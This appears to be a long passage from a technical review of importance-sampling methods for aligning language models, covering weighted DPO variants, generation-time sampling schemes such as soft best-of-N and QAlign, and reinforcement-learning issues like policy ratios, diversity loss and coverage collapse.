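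The usual DPO recipe also assumes that the responses came from the reference model, but public preference datasets often contain text from other models. In such cases, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model. This reduces the mismatch at the start but doesn't prevent the trained model from moving away from the data later.

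### Putting importance weights back

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, try to correct for that later movement. They expand the DPO loss around the starting point, where all log ratios are zero. The second-order term is the squared difference in log ratios, and it acts like a KL penalty if the pairs come from the current model. With stored pairs from the reference model it stops doing so as the two models separate. Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by

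$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

These are policy ratios for whole responses, so the weight contains no reward. With this weight, the average over stored pairs equals, in expectation, the average over fresh pairs from the current model.

Multiplying two ratios increases the variance. If the model reached the target, each policy ratio would equal a reward weight, and the second moment for a pair of independent responses would be the square of that for a single response. In the example, that is 16 at $\beta=1$ and about 2,400 at $\beta=0.5$. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the product, though their formula has "max" where the description requires "min". Of the caps they tried on summarisation, about 2.7 gave the highest win rate, roughly 92%. At the target with $\beta=0.5$, the pair D and C should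 have a weight of 88, so a cap of 2.7 removes most of the intended correction.

The main tests used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a larger reward model in place of the annotators. At $\beta=0.01$, most competing methods peaked after 30–40% of the training data and then got worse as their KL divergence grew. IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off, at a much lower divergence. On the helpful-and-harmless conversations, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO's. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, IS-DPO scored 6.3% and DPO scored 5.8%, but a method with a stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model scored 6.9%.

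Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the weights in IS-DPO act as early stopping. This explains the method's success better than accurate imitation of fresh samples, which is unlikely with such a low cap. They found that the average policy ratio on the stored responses falls during training. The average over all reference responses is always exactly 1, so a fall means that the model is moving probability to responses outside the dataset. The weights then shrink and training slows, which limits the damage from unseen responses but doesn't show which of them are good.

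Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, use importance weights for a different purpose. DPO treats all the tokens in a response alike, although a good answer can contain bad passages. Liu and colleagues imagine an ideal dataset in which every token has the same expected reward, and weight the tokens in real data to make up for the difference. The weight on a token's log ratio is

$$\exp\!\Big(\mu\cdot\mathrm{clamp}\Big(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\,-0.5,\,1.5\Big)\Big)$$

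where $\pi^+$ is a model that favours good responses, $\pi^-$ is one that favours bad responses, and $\mu$ is 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones. This is an estimated reward weight for a single token. It has to be an estimate because preference data don't include token rewards, and the clamp reduces its variance by keeping weights in chosen responses between 0.6 and 4.5. The weights apply to each token's term separately, so they don't multiply up over a long response.

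The best version of TIS-DPO obtains $\pi^+$ by ordinary DPO and $\pi^-$ by DPO with the preferences reversed. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset, this version raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 74.4% with DPO to 96.7%, with almost no change in helpfulness. Equal weights gave 74.9% and random weights 21%, so the estimated weights contain useful information. However, TIS-DPO used two extra DPO runs to estimate them. A version without these extra runs, which obtains $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ by prompting one model to be harmless or harmful, reached only 75.9%.

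TIS-DPO's weights stay fixed during training and cover only tokens in the stored responses, so they don't reflect any shift in the model's probability toward other responses. Liu and colleagues report that the reward of chosen responses rises under TIS-DPO and falls under DPO. But they include the token weights when calculating that reward, so it can rise even if the chosen responses as a whole become less likely.

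## The case for weighting at generation time

The methods so far all change the model's parameters. A developer can instead leave the reference model unchanged, draw several responses to each query, and use the reward weights to choose which one to return. This avoids the errors of fitting a model. It also doesn't rely on generalising from other prompts, because the samples come from the prompt being answered. However, it requires extra computation on every query.

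### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-$N$ was described earlier as the distribution $p_N$ that a model learns from $N$ fresh responses per prompt. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun et al., 2025) proposes it as a way to generate text. The method scores $N$ reference responses and samples one with probabilities given by the self-normalised weights $\hat w_i$.

They prove that the output distribution approaches $\pi^*$ as $N$ grows. A response $y$ can come up as any of the $N$ draws, so by symmetry

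$$p_N(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{\frac1N\big(\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)+\sum_{i=2}^{N}\exp(r(x,y_i)/\beta)\big)}\right]$$

The denominator is an average of exponentiated rewards. It approaches $Z(x)$ as $N$ grows, which leaves the formula for $\pi^*$. For finite $N$, Jensen's inequality (the average of $1/S$ is at least one over the average of $S$) gives

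$$\frac{p_N(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\ge\frac{N}{N-1+w(x,y)}$$

A response can fall far below its target probability only if its reward weight is large compared with $N$. Taking logarithms and averaging over the target then gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\,p_N)\le\log\Big(1+\frac{\chi^2}{N}\Big)$$

where $\chi^2$ is the variance of the reward weights, the same quantity that determines the effective sample size.

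In the four-response example at $\beta=0.5$, the bound is 0.39 nats for $N=100$, and the true divergence is about 0.1. At $N=1{,}000$ the bound is 0.046 and the true value is below 0.001. Verdun and colleagues state that the $1/N$ rate can't be improved in general, but for a fixed prompt and $\beta$ the divergence seems to fall faster. The probabilities in $p_N$ are off by amounts of order $1/N$, and a small KL divergence grows with the square of such errors, so it should eventually fall as $1/N^2$.

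Ordinary best-of-$N$ is the limit as $\beta$ goes to zero with $N$ fixed, because the highest-scoring response then takes all the weight. In the example, best-of-100 returns D 63% of the time and C 37% of the time, and almost never returns A or B. In ordinary best-of-$N$, the number of samples determines both the compute used and the distance from the reference model. With soft best-of-$N$, $\beta$ sets the target and $N$ determines how closely the output matches it, although the $\log N$ limit on how far $p_N$ can move still applies.

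### QAlign: a chain of edits

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, object to drawing the samples independently. They want many draws from $\pi^*$ so that they can return the most common answer. With independent samples, this becomes weighted majority voting, where each final answer gets the sum of the weights of the responses that reach it. The votes converge to the right proportions, but early samples don't guide later ones. If the reference model rarely produces high-reward responses, more computation mostly produces more low-reward ones.

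Their method, QAlign, repeatedly edits a single response. It starts with a draw from the reference model and then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a position in the current response $y$ uniformly at random.
2. Keep the text before that position and let the reference model write a new ending, which gives $y'$.
3. Move to $y'$ with the probability below, and otherwise stay at $y$.

$$\min\left\{1,\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y')-r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}$$

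QAlign accepts or rejects each edit using the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which makes the long-run share of time spent on each response equal its target probability. The acceptance probability can be computed without $Z$ or $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. $Z$ cancels in the ratio of target probabilities, and the reference probabilities cancel because the new endings come from the reference model. QAlign can therefore run on a private model through any interface that continues a given text. The ratio of the responses' lengths remains because longer responses have more positions to pick from. For an edit that leaves the length unchanged and lowers the reward by 1, the acceptance probability is 37% at $\beta=1$ and 14% at $\beta=0.5$.

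The method depends on keeping good beginnings. If every edit rewrote the whole response, the chain in the four-response example at $\beta=0.5$ would take about 100 steps to reach D and would then stay there for about 230 steps at a time. In the long run it would spend the correct 69% of its time on D, but 100 proposals would still miss D 37% of the time, the same as 100 independent draws. The chain does better only if partial improvements raise the reward, so that later edits can build on them.

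In the main experiments, Faria and Smith applied QAlign to an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and compared it with other ways of using 1,024 responses per question. The tests cover competition mathematics (MATH500), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), misleading questions (TruthfulQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Redux) and instruction following (IFEval). The last row shows results for ordinary majority voting with a version of the same model trained with DPO.

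| Method | Average | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU-Redux | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.5 | 74.3 | 31.6 | 57.1 | 45.3 | 59.3 |
| Majority vote | 62.3 | 86.3 | 49.4 | 59.4 | 43.7 | 72.6 |
| Weighted majority vote | 59.2 | 85.2 | 53.0 | 62.2 | 46.1 | 49.5 |
| QAlign | 67.1 | 87.8 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 51.5 | 75.4 |
| DPO, majority vote | 65.6 | 87.9 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 45.4 | 76.2 |

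QAlign has the best average even though it generates only about half as many tokens, because each edit rewrites half the response on average. Its lead over the DPO model comes entirely from MATH500 and TruthfulQA. Weighted voting has a lower average than unweighted voting only because of IFEval. Responses there have no single final answer, so voting means picking the response that overlaps most with the others. Without IFEval, weighted voting averages 61.6 and unweighted voting 59.7.

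Faria and Smith also plotted error against total computation. Averaged over the five tests, QAlign ended with lower error than weighted voting and best-of-$N$ at equal computation. It also ended with slightly lower error than the DPO model with voting, which started lower but levelled off sooner. They also trained a reward model for mathematics and used it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On GSM8K, best-of-$N$ temporarily had lower error than QAlign, but then the error of best-of-$N$ began to rise, which they attribute to flaws in the reward model. On a variant of GSM8K with altered numbers and irrelevant details, QAlign only matched plain majority voting.

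These results are good evidence for QAlign as a method for answering questions, but weaker evidence about distant targets. Faria and Smith chose $\beta$ on GSM8K so that the chain accepted about half its edits. If rewards were normal and each edit rewrote the whole response, that acceptance rate would imply $\sigma/\beta\approx0.95$, a target less than half a nat away. At that distance, 1,024 weighted responses are equivalent to about 400 direct draws, and weighted voting should have converged. Real edits leave some of the text unchanged, which allows a more distant target at the same acceptance rate, and rewards may vary more on the other tests. Still, if both methods use the same $\beta$, they should pick the same answers in the limit, so a gap of 5 points on MATH500 means that at least one of them was still some way from that limit.

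QAlign is also slow, because each edit can start only after the previous one finishes. With enough processors, generating 1,024 independent responses of $L$ tokens takes about as long as generating one, but a chain of 1,024 edits has to generate about $512L$ tokens in sequence.

### Adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits

In *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, Kanai and colleagues keep the weights but let each round of samples guide the next. Their method, adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits (AISP), modifies the pre-logit, the vector that a language model computes just before its final layer turns it into a score for every token. At each position $t$, AISP adds a random noise vector $v_t$ to the pre-logit and then takes the highest-scoring token. The noise is the only source of randomness, so the sequence of noise vectors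 determines the whole response.

This lets the developer do importance sampling on the noise instead of the text. Noise is easier to handle because one can shift the mean of a normal distribution towards better samples. The reference noise has mean zero and variance $\nu^2$ in each coordinate, and the target multiplies its density by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Among normal distributions with the same variance, the one closest to the target in forward KL has the target's average noise as its mean. AISP estimates that average in rounds. With $u_t$ as the current mean, each round draws noise around $u_t$, generates and scores the responses, and computes

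$$\hat w_i\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_i}{\beta}-\frac{1}{\nu^2}\sum_t u_t\cdot v_t^{(i)}\Big),\qquad u_t\leftarrow\sum_i\hat w_i\,v_t^{(i)}$$

The second term in the exponent corrects for the shifted proposal, as $\pi_{\text{ref}}/q$ does in BRAIn. In practice, Kanai and colleagues multiply this term by 0.001 or less to keep the calculation stable, which nearly removes the correction. The target then moves with the proposal, as it does in repeated reweighting without a correction. AISP also returns the highest-scoring response from any round. It therefore searches for high reward instead of sampling from $\pi^*$.

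The averages must be very noisy. Each pre-logit in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 4,096 numbers, so a 128-token response involves more than 500,000 noise values, but the experiments used only 32 samples per round. The new mean probably stays close to the noise that produced the few best responses, so the next round samples variations on those responses.

With 32 rounds of 32 samples, AISP earned a higher average reward than best-of-1,024 with standard sampling in all 12 combinations of dataset, language model and reward model. The paper's claim of an improvement of up to about 40% comes from the largest percentage gain, from −2.38 to −1.39. That percentage means little because the zero of the reward scale is arbitrary. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 1 point would imply winning about 73% of comparisons. But in that setting GPT-4 preferred AISP in 51% of comparisons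 and best-of-1,024 in 42%, so AISP won 55% of the comparisons that weren't ties. By GPT-4's preferences, AISP won nine of the 12 settings, tied two and narrowly lost one.

AISP trailed best-of-$N$ for the first few rounds and overtook it later. The rounds must run in sequence, but a developer can make up for the smaller batches by processing several prompts at once. With four prompts of similar length processed together and eight samples for each, AISP took 7.4 seconds per prompt, compared with 6.8 for best-of-32.

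### Resampling partial responses

Unlike QAlign and AISP, which score only finished responses, sequential Monte Carlo scores partial ones so that it can stop generating those that look bad. The developer starts $N$ responses in parallel and pauses after each chunk of text to score them, draw $N$ of them with replacement in proportion to their weights, and continue from the copies. Verdun and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Puri and colleagues that does this for mathematical reasoning, with a reward model that scores individual steps. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent for diffusion models, where the score comes from a prediction of the finished output.

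The ideal score for a partial response is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over all its continuations under the reference model. This is the same intractable sum that prevents direct sampling from $\pi^*$, so practical methods have to approximate it.

With good scores, the reduction in variance can be enormous. Take $\sigma/\beta=4$, where weights on whole responses have a second moment of 8.9 million. Suppose that a response consists of 16 chunks with independent, normally distributed rewards that add up to the total. Each chunk then has $\sigma/\beta=1$ and a second moment of only 2.7. With $N=100$, the variance of the estimate of $Z$, relative to $Z^2$, is

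$$\Big(1+\frac{e-1}{100}\Big)^{16}-1\approx0.31$$

Weighting complete responses would need about 28 million of them for the same precision.

Resampling also adds variance, since chance partly decides which partial responses survive. In this example, two of the final responses have about a one-in-three chance of descending from the same first chunk, so 100 responses contain less variety than 100 independent ones would. Poor intermediate scores add more variance. If each score has an independent error that shifts the log weight by about 1, and the developer corrects for it at the next pause, most rounds add a new error and remove the previous one, which multiplies the second moment of their weights by $e^2\approx7.4$. Without that correction, the method samples from the wrong target.

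Verdun and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which a response consists of independent symbols and its reward is the average of their rewards. If there are 100 symbols, each right half the time, choosing the best of four candidates for every symbol gets about 94 right. Choosing the best of four complete responses generates the same number of symbols but gets only about 55 right, and finding one with 94 right would take about $10^{21}$ complete responses. Verdun and colleagues acknowledge that real text has neither independent tokens nor additive rewards. A first step that looks good can lead to a poor response, and scoring every token with a large reward model may take more compute than the sampling saves.

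### The Residual Alignment Model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, make scoring every token cheaper by training a small language model $Q_\theta$ to act as the weight on a large frozen one. The combined model is

$$P_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,Q_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Training raises the log-probability that $Q_\theta$ gives to good responses and, with a small coefficient, lowers the log-probability it gives to the frozen model's own responses. At generation time, the frozen model proposes several candidates for the next token, $Q_\theta$ weights them, and the decoder samples one according to those weights. This is self-normalised importance sampling on single tokens, so the user doesn't have to wait for complete responses.

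Weighting token by token does not in general give exactly the distribution above, although Liu, Liu and colleagues claim that it does. Suppose both models give the first tokens "a" and "b" a probability of one half each. After "a", both give the same continuation a probability of one, and after "b", both give the same two continuations a probability of one half each. The products of the probabilities for complete responses add up to 0.25 for "a" and 0.125 for "b", so the combined model should start with "a" two thirds of the time. Token-by-token weighting starts with "a" half the time, because it doesn't account for how much the two models' predictions will overlap later. Sequential Monte Carlo tries to estimate this overlap. Leaving out the estimate avoids multiplying weights over a long response, which keeps the variance low but biases the result.

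Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that their method reduces variance but support this with reasoning rather than measurements. Part of the reduction comes from applying the weights only when the module's next-token distribution is within 0.1 nats of the frozen model's, and otherwise keeping the frozen model's token. They do this for modules under 7 billion parameters, which includes all those in the main experiments.

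Adding a 1-billion-parameter module to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its length-adjusted win rate on summaries, as judged by GPT-4, from 65.7% to 70.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the full model reached 70.1%. Adding a module to a DPO-trained version raised its win rate for helpfulness from 68.0% to 72.2%. With 300 test examples, any single 4-point gain could be due to chance, but the module improved every model on every measure in the main results. According to the paper, training the module takes a quarter of the computation of fine-tuning the full model. A developer can also attach one module to several frozen models if they share its vocabulary.

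### Cost per query and cost per training prompt

Weighting in training requires generating $N$ responses per training prompt once, while weighting at generation time requires $N$ responses for every query. Suppose generating a response takes one unit of compute, scoring it takes one, and training on it takes three. With 10,000 training prompts and 16 responses each, one pass of training takes 800,000 units, including generation and scoring. Soft best-of-16 takes 32 units per query, compared with one for a single response from the trained model. Training therefore uses less compute overall after about 26,000 queries, which a popular chatbot would pass quickly.

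QAlign reaches that point sooner. Faria and Smith estimate that DPO training for the Tülu model takes about $1.75\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. If responses average 300 tokens, answering one question using 1,024 edits, an 8-billion-parameter model and a reward model of the same size takes about $5\times10^{15}$ operations. DPO training therefore takes as much computation as answering roughly 3,500 questions with QAlign.

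Generation-time weighting makes more sense when there are few queries and good answers are valuable, when the model's weights are private, or when users want different rewards. It can also adapt the number of draws to the difficulty of the query. If a checker can identify right answers, the developer can stop at the first one, which takes two draws on average for a query the model gets right half the time and 1,000 for one it gets right once in a thousand.

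### What distillation loses

An obvious compromise is to run a compute-heavy sampling method on training prompts and then fine-tune the model on its outputs. Gui, Garbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, tried this with best-of-$n$ responses and ordinary maximum likelihood. They found that it used data inefficiently and improved only marginally on the reference model.

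One likely reason is that little of each selected response reflects the selection. The best-of-8 distribution is at most 1.2 nats from the reference model, while a 200-token response might have a log-probability of −200 nats. Most of the loss therefore comes from wording that the reference model would have produced anyway. Discarding the other seven responses also loses information about what to avoid. Pairing the best response with the worst, which Gui, Garbacea and Veitch considered next, recovers some of that information, because features common to both largely cancel.

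A better loss function can make distillation more efficient, but distillation still has disadvantages. Faria and Smith point out that one model trained on all prompts has to give up accuracy on individual prompts to do well on average. A distilled model also returns its first response unchecked, whereas best-of-$N$ scores the response that the user will receive. Finally, distillation fixes $\beta$ and the reward at training time, so a developer must retrain the model to change either.

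Developers can combine training with weighting at generation time. For normally distributed rewards with $\sigma/\beta=4$, training a model to match the target for $\sigma/\beta=2$ and applying the rest of the weight at generation time cuts the second moment of the generation-time weights from 8.9 million to 55. Each query then needs dozens of responses instead of millions, if the trained model matches its intermediate target.

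## Whether reinforcement learning escapes the same limits

High variance and poor coverage come from drawing samples far from the target. Reinforcement learning seems to avoid this because it samples from the model being trained, which moves towards the target as it improves. It also minimises reverse KL, whose gradient contains the reward rather than its exponential. Sceptics argue that reinforcement learning has the same difficulties in other forms, such as unstable policy ratios, lost diversity and gradients that vanish when good responses are rare.

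### Graded rewards and right-or-wrong rewards

The argument for reinforcement learning is strongest when rewards are graded. Suppose, as before, that rewards are normally distributed, and also that training can shift the model's mean reward but not its spread. The target's mean lies $\sigma/\beta$ standard deviations above the reference model's. If the model has moved $s$ standard deviations so far, the KL divergence between the model and the target is $(\sigma/\beta-s)^2/2$ in both directions, so weighted likelihood and reinforcement learning have the same expected gradient and differ only in noise. The table gives the number of responses needed to estimate the first gradient with a standard error of 10% when both methods subtract the average multiplier.

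| σ/β | Reinforcement learning | Weighted likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 960 |
| 2 | 200 | 22,900 |
| 3 | 200 | 3.3 million |

Reinforcement learning needs so few samples because it learns from ordinary responses. Hundreds of comparisons between responses slightly above average and responses slightly below it are enough to find the direction of improvement. Training then extrapolates in that direction, even though no excellent response has been sampled. This works only if whatever makes ordinary responses slightly better also makes rare responses excellent.

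When rewards are only right or wrong, a model has no slightly better responses to learn from. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model is right with probability $p$, the policy gradient from one response has a signal-to-noise ratio of at most $\sqrt p$ in any direction. Estimating even one component of the gradient therefore takes on the order of $1/p$ responses, as many as reweighting takes. GRPO compares each response with the average of its group, so a group in which every answer is wrong produces no update. With groups of eight and a success rate of 1%, this happens 92% of the time.

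Reinforcement learning does need fewer responses per right answer after its first success. Suppose the success rate starts at one in 10,000 and doubles after each right answer. The first right answer takes about 10,000 responses, the second 5,000, the third 2,500 and so on, for a total of about 20,000. Half of those responses come before the first improvement, while the model in training is still the reference model. Reweighting gets the same benefit from later samples if its proposal is updated as sampling proceeds.

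### Two peaks and a model that can fit only one

The two KL directions lead to different models when the model can't represent the target. Suppose responses to a question differ only in level of detail, measured on a numerical scale. The target has two equal peaks, one at −3 for brief answers and one at 3 for thorough ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. People dislike the half-explained answers in between. Now suppose the model can represent only a single normal distribution.

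| Model | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Centred at 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Centred at 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |

Forward KL favours the wide distribution because it covers both peaks, but that model gives 36% of its answers within 1.5 units of the middle, compared with 7% for the target. Reverse KL favours the narrow distribution, which gives good answers but never brief ones. Someone who wants one reliable answer would prefer the narrow model, but it leaves out half the range of good answers, which matters if the model is meant to reflect all of them.

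The example exaggerates the problem for real language models. A large network can represent two peaks by choosing between them in its first few words, and if it can represent $\pi^*$ exactly, both directions of KL have the same optimum. The EXO experiments favoured reverse KL, but they used small models. Reverse KL also has a practical weakness in this example, because a model that has settled on thorough answers produces almost no brief ones, so its samples don't reveal the other peak.

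The KL directions also differ in gradient noise. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares them for distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher. When the student already matches the teacher, the reverse-KL gradient is exactly zero for every sample, while ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs still has noise that shrinks only as the sample grows. But if the student often gives responses that are extremely unlikely under the teacher, the log ratios become large, and the reverse-KL gradient can be noisier than the fine-tuning gradient by an arbitrarily large factor.

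The result near the teacher supports reinforcement learning less than it appears to, because it compares reinforcement learning with plain fine-tuning. Subtracting Korbak and colleagues' baseline from a forward-KL gradient also removes all the noise at the target, so low noise near the target depends on the choice of estimator as well as the direction of KL.

### How training loses diversity

Some loss of diversity comes from the target itself. In the four-response example, the reference distribution has an entropy of 1.07 nats, while the target has 1.30 nats at $\beta=1$ and 0.80 at $\beta=0.5$. Strong weighting therefore reduces diversity even when the model fits the target perfectly.

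Right-or-wrong rewards give a cleaner test, because the target then keeps the relative probabilities of all right answers. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that an ideal reinforcement learning step also preserves these relative probabilities if it maximises reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current model. Such a step multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor.

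An actual policy gradient step doesn't. REINFORCE, the basic method from which PPO and GRPO descend, changes each response's logit $\theta_y$ (the score that the model converts into a probability) in proportion to

$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the current average reward. The factor $\pi_\theta(y)$ makes common right answers grow faster than rare ones. Suppose that two right answers have probabilities of 20% and 10%, and a single wrong answer has the other 70%. With exact gradients and very small steps, $e^{-\theta_1}-e^{-\theta_2}$ stays constant, which determines the whole path. When the model reaches 99% accuracy, the two right answers have probabilities of about 92% and 7%. Reweighting the original distribution to the same accuracy would give 66% and 33%.

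This calculation involves no sampling noise and assumes that the model can adjust each response separately. Parameter sharing in a real network could strengthen or weaken the effect. A KL penalty eventually restores the two-to-one ratio, but if the penalty is weak, the model may be far from that ratio for most of training.

Sampling noise also reduces diversity. Huang, Yan and colleagues consider a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples with no selection. The average update is zero, so no response is favoured in advance, but the responses that happen to be sampled become more likely in the next round. The researchers prove that expected entropy falls if entropy is a concave function of the parameters over the range of possible updates.

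In the four-response example, if each round refits the model exactly to 100 of its own responses, the chance that two draws differ falls by 1% per round on average and halves after about 69 rounds. With eight responses per round, it halves after about five rounds. Gentler updates greatly slow the decline. If each round moves the probabilities only a tenth of the way towards the response frequencies in eight new samples, halving takes about 550 rounds.

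To check that reinforcing common responses isn't the whole explanation, Huang, Yan and colleagues reversed the update, making every sampled response less likely. Their theorem predicts that expected entropy still falls, through rare but large drops, even though lowering the probability of common responses most often might be expected to spread out the probabilities. Their experiments showed such large drops. However, the theorem applies only where the concavity condition holds. With only two possible responses and one logit, the condition fails once the likelier response's probability exceeds about 82%, and small updates beyond that point raise expected entropy slightly.

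Repeated reweighting has the same noise problem, because each round also trains on a finite sample from the latest model. A single round from a fixed reference model doesn't accumulate these errors. Huang, Yan and colleagues propose reducing the loss in reinforcement learning by penalising changes in the relative probabilities of right answers. The model can still move probability from wrong answers to right ones.

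### Policy ratios over long responses

Reinforcement learning needs no importance weights if every update uses new responses from the current model. But generating responses is expensive, so developers often train on each batch several times or generate the next batch while training continues. The model that produced the responses then differs from the one in training, and an exact correction multiplies each response's gradient by the policy ratio

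$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Song and colleagues measured how extreme such a product can be. In their method, a language model attempts a problem, a larger model criticises the attempt, and the first model tries again. They then train the first model to give the improved answer without seeing the criticism. The exact correction is the ratio of the improved answer's probability without the criticism to its probability with it. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the log ratios averaged 0.13 per token but 142 per response, which corresponds to a factor of about $10^{62}$.

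Self-normalisation would remove a factor shared by all responses, but not the differences between them. The token log ratios had a standard deviation of 0.55, and the averages imply responses of about 1,100 tokens. If tokens varied independently, the total log ratio would have a standard deviation of about 18 nats. A response one standard deviation above the average log ratio would then have roughly 90 million times the weight of a response at the average.

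These figures compare one model under two different prompts, not a model before and after an update. An ordinary reinforcement learning update changes the model's output probabilities much less than the change of prompt does. If the log ratios are independent and roughly normal over 1,100 tokens, the policy ratios have a relative second moment of 1.1 when the standard deviation per token is 0.01, about 16 when it is 0.05, and about 60,000 when it is 0.1. A few updates may therefore cause little trouble, but the variance grows very quickly if training continues on old responses.

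Song and colleagues found that training was unstable with policy ratios even when they clipped them, and that leaving the ratios out gave better results. The resulting update is

$$A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $y$ is the second attempt and $A$ is its reward minus the average reward of first attempts. This is weighted fine-tuning with a linear weight that can be negative. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way solved 80.2% of a set of logic puzzles on its first attempt, compared with 37.3% for GRPO. Most of that gap probably comes from the criticism, since GRPO trained only on rewards. The comparison with clipped ratios is more relevant here, because in that case both versions had the same information. Fine-tuning only on correct second attempts also did worse, which is evidence that the negative weights help.

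Most practical algorithms give each token its own ratio instead of the product for the whole response. This keeps the weights small but biases the gradient. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error by a quantity proportional to $e^D-1$, where $D$ is the sum of the absolute log ratios over all tokens. With 1,100 tokens and an average absolute log ratio of 0.01, $D$ is 11 and $e^D$ is about 60,000, so the bound does little to guarantee a small error for long responses.

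Their own method, selective importance sampling (SIS), applies a random test to each token. If $w_t$ is the token's ratio and $M_t$ is the largest ratio for any possible token at that position, the token passes with probability $w_t/M_t$. A token that passes gets a weight of 1, and one that fails keeps the weight $w_t$. To save computation, SIS looks for the largest ratio only among the few tokens to which the old model gave the highest probabilities.

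Li and colleagues argue that this adds no bias, because the tokens that pass follow the current model's distribution. That would be right if training discarded the tokens that fail. Since it keeps them, the average weight for a token with ratio $w$ is

$$\frac{w}{M}\cdot1+\Big(1-\frac{w}{M}\Big)w=w\Big(1+\frac{1-w}{M}\Big)$$

With $M=4$, a token that should have a weight of 2 gets 1.5 on average, and one that should have 0.5 gets about 0.56. SIS therefore shrinks the ratios towards 1 and, like clipping, accepts some bias in exchange for less variance. Li and colleagues tested it with GRPO and other algorithms on Qwen3 models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, using mathematics and search-engine tasks. They report consistent gains and better stability on old responses, with about 1% more training time. The method may well be a useful form of shrinkage, but these results don't show that exact correction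 has become practical.

The reward weight has an advantage here because it depends only on the response's reward and the normalising constant. It doesn't become more extreme as responses get longer unless the rewards do, and it stays correct however often the developer reuses the sample. The advantage disappears once the developer changes the proposal and corrects for the change, because the weight then includes a ratio of whole-response probabilities again.

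### Coverage collapse with exact gradients

Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can make the best response exponentially rare while the average reward rises, which they call coverage collapse. This can happen even with exact gradients, which have no sampling noise, and a separate parameter for every response. A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent it if the penalty is weak enough to let the model get close to the maximum reward. A stronger penalty would limit both the collapse and the improvement.

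The construction has one prompt. The developer will accept a shortfall in reward of $\varepsilon$, which is at most 1/64. The best response has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 1/6. The second-best has a reward of $1-3\varepsilon$ and an initial probability of 1/3. About $1/\varepsilon$ worthless responses share the remaining half of the probability.

At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the second-best response has a reward of 0.97 and the average is 0.49. The first update raises the best response's logit by an amount proportional to $\tfrac16(1-0.49)=0.085$, and the second-best's by $\tfrac13(0.97-0.49)=0.16$. The second-best's logit grows almost twice as fast because that response started out twice as common. As probability moves away from the worthless responses, the second-best becomes dominant and the best eventually becomes rarer. The best response's gradient shrinks along with its probability,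 so it recovers very slowly.

The theorem gives explicit constants. The next table shows the resulting bounds for a learning rate of 0.2, assuming the model eventually gets within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward and stays there.

| ε | Second-best reward | Expected draws to see the best response after the collapse | Minimum number of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.7 to 37 | 1 |
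| 0.001 | 0.997 | 390 to 8,100 | 680 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | 10 billion to 220 billion | 57 billion |

The collapse is dramatic only when the two best responses have almost the same reward. In the last row, a model that always gives the second-best response loses 0.0003 of a possible 1, which a developer who cares only about reward would hardly notice. The collapse matters more if the reward doesn't measure something valuable about the rarer response, or if the developer wants the model to give both responses.

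The theorem is also about reaching nearly maximal reward, rather than matching $\pi^*$ closely at a moderate temperature. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum with a fixed reference requires $\beta$ to be at most $3\varepsilon/\log4$, which is about 0.02 when $\varepsilon=0.01$. The penalty is then too weak to stop the collapse until the best response has become very rare.

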